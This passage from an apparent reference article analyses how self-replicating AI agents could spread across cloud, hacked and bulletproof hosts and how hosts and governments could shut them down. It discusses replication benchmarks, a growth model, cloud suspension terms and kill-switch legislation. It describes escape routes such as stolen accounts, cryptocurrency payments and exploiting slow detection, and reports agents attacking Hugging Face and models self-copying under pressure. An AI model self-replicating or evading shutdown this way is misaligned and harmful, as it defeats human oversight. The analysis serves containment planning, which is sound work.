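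If the agent runs on copied or published weights on rented machines, each cloud or hosting company can end the rental and erase the disk, but only for the copies on its own machines. Srizbi's owners kept their control servers in one building, while an agent with copies at five cloud companies would not depend on a single building. Rustock in 2011 is a closer comparison because its servers were at five hosting companies, but its infected computers still needed those servers. Air and colleagues found that each copy of the agent in their tests had everything it needed to run on its own, so if four companies shut down their copies, the fifth could replace them.

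Even a complete shutdown may not be final if other people have the weights. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that authorities might still stop the weights from spreading if only a limited group has received them. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model small enough to run on an unmonitored group of machines, it may be effectively impossible to keep people from running it.

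An agent may also run on hacked machines or at a bulletproof host. The owner of a hacked machine would want to remove the agent but may not know it is there, while a bulletproof host may know and do nothing. In either case, a carrier can disconnect the machine. If many copies were at a host like McColo, its upstream carriers could isolate all of them, but copies elsewhere would not be affected. The isolated copies could keep running offline and spread again if the host found a new carrier.

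### Tests of the steps needed to rent a machine

To rent its own machines, an agent has to get money and an account, install itself and then avoid losing the machines. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of such abilities. They cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto new machines and keeping it there. The tests, which are simplified and run in controlled environments, include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company.

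Air and colleagues summarise the early results. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts would still meet it about half the time if the attempts are independent. A real cloud company might become suspicious after the second or third failure.

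AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows how fast scores had risen. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60 per cent. They were better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access to them.

A real agent would have to complete these steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Refusing service targets the last step, staying on a machine, which was among the steps the models did worst on.

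In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud machines. Models have improved quickly in the several months since. An identity check also wouldn't have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they used a sandbox that a legitimate customer had rented.

### Tests of copying onto hacked machines

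Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a machine and set up a working copy of a model on it without human help. They ran more than 1,000 trials in 2026, most of them with the agent and its target in separate compartments of one server. The target had a single deliberate weakness and no other defences. The researchers told the agent to break in and install the copy, and they counted the trial as a success if the copy answered requests.

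The researchers leave out trials in which the model refused the task. Their success rates are lower if the refusals count as failures:

| Model running the agent | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
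| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 trials, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B also scored 33 per cent, but samples this small don't establish that it is as good as GPT-5.4. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 in nine months is far too large to be chance.

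Qwen3.5-122B often had more trouble copying itself than breaking in. It gained full control of the target in 30 of the 47 trials it didn't refuse, but only nine ended with a working copy. An earlier study by Pan and colleagues, which Air and colleagues cite, gave an older and smaller Qwen model direct access to the target, and the model copied itself 70 per cent of the time.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They prepared rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B once on the Canadian one. It copied itself to the next machine, and that copy then attacked the third. The model was running on all four within 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the test. In a longer series of laboratory trials, Qwen3.5-122B made the second copy 9 per cent of the time and the third 6 per cent,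 again leaving out refusals.

These experiments measured what a model can do when told to copy itself. They don't show that a model would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues say AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when the task put them under pressure and the models had access to suitable machines.

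In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look much less alarming at a real company with even moderate monitoring. He added that an intruder who sent a 100-gigabyte model through a company's network after every break-in would be very noticeable.

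Air and colleagues concede most of this. The agents knew which machine to attack, and every target had the powerful graphics processors (GPUs) that the model needed. In the real world, an agent's main obstacle would probably be finding such machines with weaknesses it could exploit. The researchers are less convinced that copying the model would expose an agent, because companies that work with AI routinely move large models. Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, as any developer might.

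### How quickly hosts would have to close the copies

A simple growth model, made for this reference with invented rates, illustrates how much depends on speed. Each running copy starts λ new copies a day, and a share *q* of those lands at unwilling hosts, which here include hacked machines whose owners haven't noticed. Willing hosts close copies at a rate of μ a day, so a copy there lasts 1/μ days on average. Carriers or others close copies at unwilling hosts at a rate of ν a day, so a copy there lasts 1/ν days on average.

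A copy at a willing host starts λ/μ others before it closes, and a copy at an unwilling host starts λ/ν. On average, each copy therefore starts this many others:

R = λ[(1 − q)/μ + q/ν]

The number of copies shrinks only if R is below 1.

Suppose that each copy starts a new one every four days (λ = 0.25), willing hosts close copies after two days on average (μ = 0.5), and one new copy in ten lands at an unwilling host (*q* = 0.1). A copy at a willing host then starts half a copy on average. Nine-tenths of copies are at such hosts, so they contribute 0.45 to R. To keep R from exceeding 1, the copies at unwilling hosts can contribute at most 0.55. They are a tenth of the total, so each can start at most 5.5 others, which means somebody must cut them off within about 22 days on average.

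This limit changes a lot with the other numbers:

| New copies per copy per day | Share at unwilling hosts | Average life at willing hosts | Longest average life at unwilling hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 1 day | 31 days |
| 0.25 | 10% | 2 days | 22 days |
| 0.25 | 20% | 2 days | 12 days |
| 0.25 | 10% | 4 days | 4 days |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2 days | 2 days |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5 days | Growth continues even at zero |

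In the last row, the willing hosts act so slowly that the copies would keep multiplying even if every unwilling host vanished. To stop the growth in this example, a willing host would have to act in less than four and a half days, but Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company even detects an intruder.

Twenty-two days would be fast for an unwilling host, but possible. Pacific Internet Exchange disconnected Atrivo 22 days after Global Crossing dropped it. The Estonian servers that controlled Srizbi lasted about 13 hours. But people complained about McColo for years before its carriers acted, and Dutch investigators seized the servers linked to Stark a year after the European Union sanctioned the company.

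If nobody closes the copies at unwilling hosts, refusal elsewhere only slows the growth. At the rates in the first example, the number of copies would eventually double every 16 days, compared with every three days if no host refused. Even if every willing host closed its copies immediately, the number would double every 28 days.

An agent that has just escaped is in a weaker position than these averages suggest, because it may lose its only copy before making another. At the rates in the first example, the first copy and all its descendants would die out 92 per cent of the time, even if nobody ever closed a copy at an unwilling host. This assumes that the first copy starts at a willing host and that a copy is equally likely to be closed on any day, however long it has been running. Over ten separate escapes, however, the chance that at least one would not die out is 56 per cent. Hosts would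 gain a great deal by acting while there are only a few copies, but they couldn't rely on stopping every escape.

Growth is much faster in Palisade's public simulator. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, using the success rates and copying times from the experiments. That is about 19 new copies per copy per day. To stop this growth, hosts would have to close each copy within 76 minutes on average, even if all of them were willing to act. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of weak targets, and the researchers call its result an upper limit.

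The illustration here has no limit on machines or money either, and it assumes that the rates never change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which evade detection or earn money better than others would gradually replace them. In the illustration, this would mean that a growing share of copies end up at unwilling hosts and survive longer there. Hosts would also learn, because after identifying one copy they could look for others like it.

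### The argument that shutdown could become infeasible

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR described this threat in a 2024 post on what they called rogue replication. Later works repeat the main steps of the argument. *The Closing Window* cites METR in saying that an agent could obtain computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. It concludes that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous system with these abilities could be extraordinarily difficult.

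The main difference between a rogue agent and a botnet is that the agent can adapt. Srizbi's owners had to register domain names and rent servers to recover their bots, but an agent of the kind METR described could do that work itself, and so could every copy of it. There might also be no owner to arrest.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further, concluding that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably. This seems too strong, because closing a server still removes a copy, and enough closures can make the total shrink. Whether the total shrinks depends on how fast the copies multiply and where they can hide, and nobody has measured either outside a laboratory.

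*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone if early containment failed. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Data centre walls might protect many of the machines inside, but the pulses could badly damage power grids, which people also need. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack.

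Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet. One way would be for the largest carriers to withdraw all their routes at the same moment, which would cut off the whole world the way carriers cut off McColo. Most of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and Vermeer doubts that the US government could control them all at once. A capable AI might also set up other routes through smaller networks.

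Disabling the domain name system might be easier, because American organisations run nine of the twelve groups of root servers at its top. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses instead of names, as Rustock's bots did. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links.

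Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. Unlike a bot that has lost its control server, a copy of the AI with its own weights could keep working on whatever it could still reach, and somebody would have to find and erase it. Vermeer points out that people would have to organise that work without the internet.

His last option is to release specialised AI tools. Some would spread and occupy the computing power that the rogue AI needed, while others would hunt for its copies and delete them. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but they are speculative and people might lose control of them too. A tool with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might be difficult to restrain. It would at least be able to run in large data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal computing power one machine at a time.

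Vermeer concludes that existing tools may be ineffective, so governments need to prevent such a crisis and plan for it together. His conclusion doesn't extend to hosting companies refusing service, because he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre. He says these would probably be better if authorities knew where the AI was. His paper shows how few options would remain if authorities acted too late.

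### Hardware, rent and payments

The main reply to METR's argument is that a capable model needs expensive machines. A botnet owner in 2009 could buy access to a thousand infected computers for $6, but most home computers can't run a large AI model. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and Air and colleagues ran it on two data-centre GPUs that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. A stolen model from a leading developer might need much more hardware. Only a small share of the servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, so a rogue agent would have fewer places to hide, and fewer companies would have to be persuaded to refuse it service.

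This reply is getting weaker as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B made working copies more often than the larger Qwen3.5-122B, and the smaller model needed only one GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour. According to Air and colleagues, it is also small enough to run on a high-end home graphics card.

Rent would still limit an agent that had to earn its own money. At $1 to $2 an hour, a copy costs $24 to $48 a day, and a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000. The Storm botnet's pharmaceutical spam brought in an estimated $7,000 to $9,000 a day, enough to rent about 150 to 375 copies. But a copy that could sell its work for more than $2 an hour would cover its rent. A capable agent might find it harder to get a customer to pay it and a cloud company to accept its money than to do work worth that much.

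Payments also leave records. If one account pays for copies of the agent at several cloud companies, the bank that holds the account can cut off the money for all of them, even if it doesn't know where they run. Checks on new customers could make it harder for the agent to open another account. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strong identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud companies, financial services and websites where people find paid work online.

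Cryptocurrency could get around some of these checks. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability because it helps an agent acquire resources, which brings the agent closer to copying itself. A bank can't freeze a cryptocurrency wallet that the agent controls. The agent would still need a hosting company that accepted cryptocurrency without asking who the customer was, and those companies are likely to be among the unwilling hosts.

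An agent that stole computing power wouldn't have to pay for it, but it would be using someone else's expensive machines, and the owner would want to remove it once the machines slowed down or the bill went up. A cloud company would probably also react faster to a customer who reported stolen GPU time than to an outsider who claimed that a paying customer was really an AI agent. An agent that paid might avoid attention for longer, but its payments would leave records that could lead investigators to its other copies.

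These replies are strongest while capable models need data centres. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, shutting down an AI confined to data centres is technically fairly simple. If it had spread widely across personal computers, shutdown would be much harder and might not be feasible. No hosting company could end a rental on those machines, and the internet providers connecting them would first have to work out which households had a copy.

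## Who could decide to cut off an AI agent, and how quickly

In the growth model above, even hosts that are willing to act must shut down a rogue agent's copies within a few days. Someone at each host therefore has to decide quickly to switch off a paying customer's machines, often without knowing what is running on them. Cloud companies can already do this under their contracts. Governments have considered requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are, and giving officials the power to order a shutdown.

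### What the cloud companies' contracts allow

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice". Under its agreement of June 2026, AWS only has to reasonably determine that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could harm other customers' systems, could expose someone to legal liability or could be fraudulent. It doesn't need a court order or a complaint from a victim. An agent that was breaking into other companies' computers or had paid with a stolen card would clearly qualify.

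AWS also doesn't have to work out who is to blame before it acts. Customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it. If they let other people use their machines and learn that one of those people is breaking the rules, they have to cut that person off at once.

AWS normally has to give 30 days' notice to end a contract, but it can do so immediately if the problem can't be fixed, or to comply with "requests of governmental entities". Officials therefore need an emergency law only when a company refuses to remove a customer.

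Google usually emails a customer about a violation and suspends the project (a customer's group of machines and data) if nobody responds in time. In a security emergency, it may suspend the project without warning. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a suspension shuts down whatever is running and locks the users out.

Sending the usual warning email could be a serious mistake with a rogue agent. If the agent opened the account itself, it will receive the email and can start copying itself elsewhere. In the Palisade experiment, a model spread from one machine to three others in under three hours. A host that suspects a rogue agent would do better to suspend the account first and explain afterwards, which both companies' terms permit.

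A hosting provider can suspend an account quickly but may be slow to notice the agent. AWS promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to run its services or comply with the law. That gives it some room to investigate threats to AWS itself but hardly allows it to search rented disks for model weights, so it would depend mostly on outward signs such as network traffic, unusual payments and complaints.

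### The American proposal to check foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes how foreign hackers can quickly rent replacement machines from another American provider after an attack, a problem Atrivo's opponents would have recognised. It also notes that foreign resellers of American cloud services may not know who their customers are.

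The checks would have worked like this:

1. Every applicant gives a name, an address, email addresses, telephone numbers and the means and source of payment. The provider also records the IP addresses from which the customer manages the account.
2. The provider uses this information to decide whether the applicant is American or foreign.
3. If the applicant is foreign, the provider verifies its identity. For a company, it also verifies anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. Providers can choose their own methods, as long as these give them a reasonable belief about who the customer is.
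4. If verification fails, the provider follows its own written procedure, which could mean refusing the account or monitoring it more closely during further attempts. It also needs a way to help legitimate customers who fail the check by mistake.

Commerce could also have told providers to refuse accounts to a particular foreign person, or to customers in a country from which many people misused American cloud services. This would have been a slow way to stop an agent that was already spreading, because Commerce would first have had to investigate and consult other agencies. It would also have been awkward, because the order would have had to name a person, a company or a country.

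The second step is the weakest. Providers wouldn't have had to verify Americans, so an agent could have claimed to be American. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected that companies would have to demand documents from Americans too, to establish who was American. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* also argues that keeping so much customer data for so long was bad practice, and that an American privacy law prohibited some of the disclosures to the government. CDT was probably right about the documents, because without them the check would have stopped only foreigners who said they were foreign.

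The proposal doesn't appear to have become law. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then, President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a related scheme in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers would check customers who rented more than a certain amount of computing power and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim argued that one advantage over chip export controls is that a provider can suspend an account at any time. But they meant the threshold to catch companies training the most advanced models, which takes thousands of chips. An agent that runs on one or two chips would be far below it.

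### Agents that use somebody else's account

An identity check would be least useful against an agent in a real customer's account. The customer passed the check when opening the account, and an agent that steals the password doesn't have to pass it again. Neither does an agent that the customer started legitimately and then lost control of.

The IP addresses in the first step might help a little, because a provider could notice somebody managing the account from an unfamiliar place. But an agent already running on the customer's own machines could manage the account from there without looking unusual.

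Providers have to look at behaviour instead. Google Cloud lists stolen account credentials and access keys among the kinds of abuse it acts on, and it notifies affected customers. Watching for such abuse still might not have exposed the agents in the Modal sandbox.

Identity checks would be more useful after a provider had become suspicious, because it could telephone a verified customer and ask whether the strange activity was theirs. An honest business could answer in minutes, and if it didn't recognise the activity, it would probably want the machines switched off.

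### The chip rule of November 2026

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes data centres look into their customers, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips in third countries. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other listed countries. That amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

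A rogue agent could do a lot without reaching this threshold. If each copy needed two such chips, 375 copies could run in one data centre before the rule applied, and even then it would apply only if the customer was based in a listed country.

The rule's treatment of uncooperative data centres is more relevant. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the rule presumes the supplier knows the data centre will use the chips in a prohibited way. A data centre therefore can't protect its chip supply by not asking who its customers are. HSF Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that operators may have to identify their customers' customers, since the rule covers services sold through intermediaries. A similar rule for AI agents could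 pressure hosts that American courts can't reach, as long as they wanted more American chips, but it wouldn't switch off the chips they already had.

The legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that export rules didn't cover renting out computing power. The bureau had also urged Congress to give it authority over such rentals, which suggests it doubted that it already had it.

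### Government orders to shut a system down

American courts can already order carriers and data centres to stop serving a customer, as one did with 3FN, and sanctions can forbid all of a country's companies from dealing with a host. Both powers were designed for human defendants. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress proposed a power meant for AI systems.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the bill, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary could issue an order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. The Secretary could also issue one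 if a system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage.

The order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary might first tell a company to block some accounts or reduce the system's computing power, and only later to switch it off. The company would have to act as soon as practicable and preserve the weights and records. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

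A company would take a fine of that size seriously, but the bill covers very few companies. It applies only to those that operate a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offer it to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It apparently would not cover a cloud company that only rented machines to someone running stolen weights. It also might not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never offered that model to outside users.

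The bill would have changed little in July 2026 even if it had covered that model. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and it started doing so before it knew whom they had attacked. An official in Washington would have learned about the agents even later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against future intrusions. He also worried that companies would do what the law required and then stop competing on safety. His first objection seems stronger. An order would be more useful when a company knew about a dangerous agent and refused to stop it, for instance because the system earned a lot of money.

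The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a developer that doesn't comply. This power, too, applies to developers and not to the hosts of stolen copies.

British politicians have come closest to proposing a power over the machines themselves. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would have to give them as much notice as possible so that they could challenge its decision in the High Court.

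The exercises are a good idea, since OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop every version of its own model. The notice is harder to reconcile with an emergency, because a week-long court challenge would protect a data centre from a foolish order but also give an agent a week to spread.

Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government didn't endorse it. In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, and the government resisted these too, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

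The government's own plans are narrower:

- In August it floated a power to direct hospitals, utilities and other essential services on which suppliers they use. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reported that this could include a ban on buying from risky ones. Such a ban would stop customers from buying a service, but it wouldn't make a host stop selling to an agent.
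- The bill would bring data centres under cyber security regulation for the first time, with Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge. It would apply only to those with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten if they serve just their owner. A small host could therefore run an agent without coming under the new rules.
- On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how such incidents happen and preventing more of them.

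Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the October clause would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Parliament would have almost no time to examine the clause. As she describes it, the clause provides for sanctions on companies that refuse, but it doesn't seem to include an emergency shutdown.

| Power | Who would have to act | Status in late 2026 |
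|---|---|---|
| US court orders and sanctions | Carriers, hosts, banks and others within US jurisdiction | Law, and used against criminal hosts |
| US chip rule | Chip suppliers and data centres | In force since 19 November, legal basis disputed |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The largest AI companies | Bill introduced in July |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Law |
| UK "kill switch" amendments | Data centres and AI operators | Proposed by backbenchers and peers, resisted by the government |
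| UK government's October amendment | AI companies | Before Parliament in late October |

### Switching off the wrong customer

Any host that acts within hours will sometimes be wrong. In an invented example, a cloud company has a million customers, ten of whom are running a rogue agent. Its alarm flags nine of the ten, but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. If the company suspended everyone flagged, it would cut off about a thousand innocent customers, and more than 99 per cent of its suspensions would be mistakes.

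Many of those customers would be running AI agents lawfully. An agent that rents machines, downloads a large model and runs overnight may be doing what its owner asked, so a provider can't treat that activity as proof that the agent is rogue.

A mistaken suspension can also be hard to reverse. Google answers most appeals within two business days, but Trotter, in *google intrusion detection problems*, complains that its automated system threatened to shut down his company's machines and that his replies had no effect. He points out that an attacker could hack one of a company's servers and send obvious attacks from it to get Google to take the whole company offline. This is only one customer's account, on an undated personal blog, but the same attack would work against any host that suspended customers automatically and ignored their replies.

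A host can act against a suspicious machine without closing the customer's account. AWS can suspend any part of a customer's service, so it could block the machine's outgoing connections while somebody telephones the owner. An agent couldn't copy itself to another company through a blocked connection. If the customer turned out to be innocent, the host could restore the connection, and the customer would have lost a few hours of service on one machine but nothing from its disk. Closing a whole data centre, as the British amendments would allow, is much cruder because it would take every other customer offline as well.

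### The money a host gives up

Hosts may also be reluctant to lose a customer's rent. A hundred copies of a rogue agent, each running on one GPU, would pay less than $5,000 a day, which is trivial for a large cloud company. The loss might matter much more to a small host that depended on one big customer, as Atrivo did on Esthost.

AWS's contract also limits how much the company could owe a customer it suspends by mistake. It excludes liability for lost profits and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service over the previous twelve months. AWS can also charge for the period of the suspension. A large provider therefore has less reason to fear a lawsuit from a wrongly suspended customer than to fear losing that customer, so it may act too readily against small customers and too slowly against large ones.

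The cost of checking everyone is a better objection. Cloud companies told Commerce that its checks would be expensive and restrictions on foreign accounts could drive customers to providers in other countries. A rule for all American providers would stop them from undercutting each other by checking less, but foreign competitors could still undercut them.

### Hosts in other countries

The 2024 proposal would not have applied to American cloud companies' foreign subsidiaries or to foreign companies. A British order would have the opposite problem. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, as saying that Britain relies too much on foreign technology companies. He sells an alternative, but he is right that a British minister can't switch off a machine in Virginia. Boost also worries that foreign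 governments could use this dependence to cut Britain off.

An agent could keep running if even one country won't act against it. Governments could try to close such gaps by agreement, or by making access to chips depend on cooperation, as the November rule does for a different purpose. Neither would work within the few days that matter once an agent is spreading. If a host refuses to cooperate, the quickest remedy is still for carriers to disconnect it, as they did with McColo.

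### Nobody collects the evidence

Krebs and Spamhaus collected the evidence against McColo, but nobody has a comparable role for AI agents. A cloud company that received a warning about one of its customers would have to judge for itself whether the sender was competent, mistaken or a competitor making trouble.

The American bill would give part of this job to CISA, the government's cyber security agency, acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the British government announced on 12 October that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. The government was also looking at ways for companies to report near misses. AISI would be a reasonable choice to check evidence, since it has had to contain agents of its own.

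Cloud companies don't seem to have a scheme specifically for sharing reports about rogue agents. In its 2024 proposal, Commerce asked whether providers should have to report "red flags", meaning signs of possible malicious activity, to the government. That requirement might have been a start, but Commerce doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats from advanced AI. However, the forum is a group of large AI developers, and most hosting companies and carriers don't belong to it.

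The cloud companies' contracts also limit what they can share. AWS promises not to disclose a customer's content to a government or any other third party unless it must do so to comply with the law or a binding order. If AWS found model weights and an agent's instructions on a rented disk, it could close the account at once, but it might need an order before it could show another cloud company what to look for.
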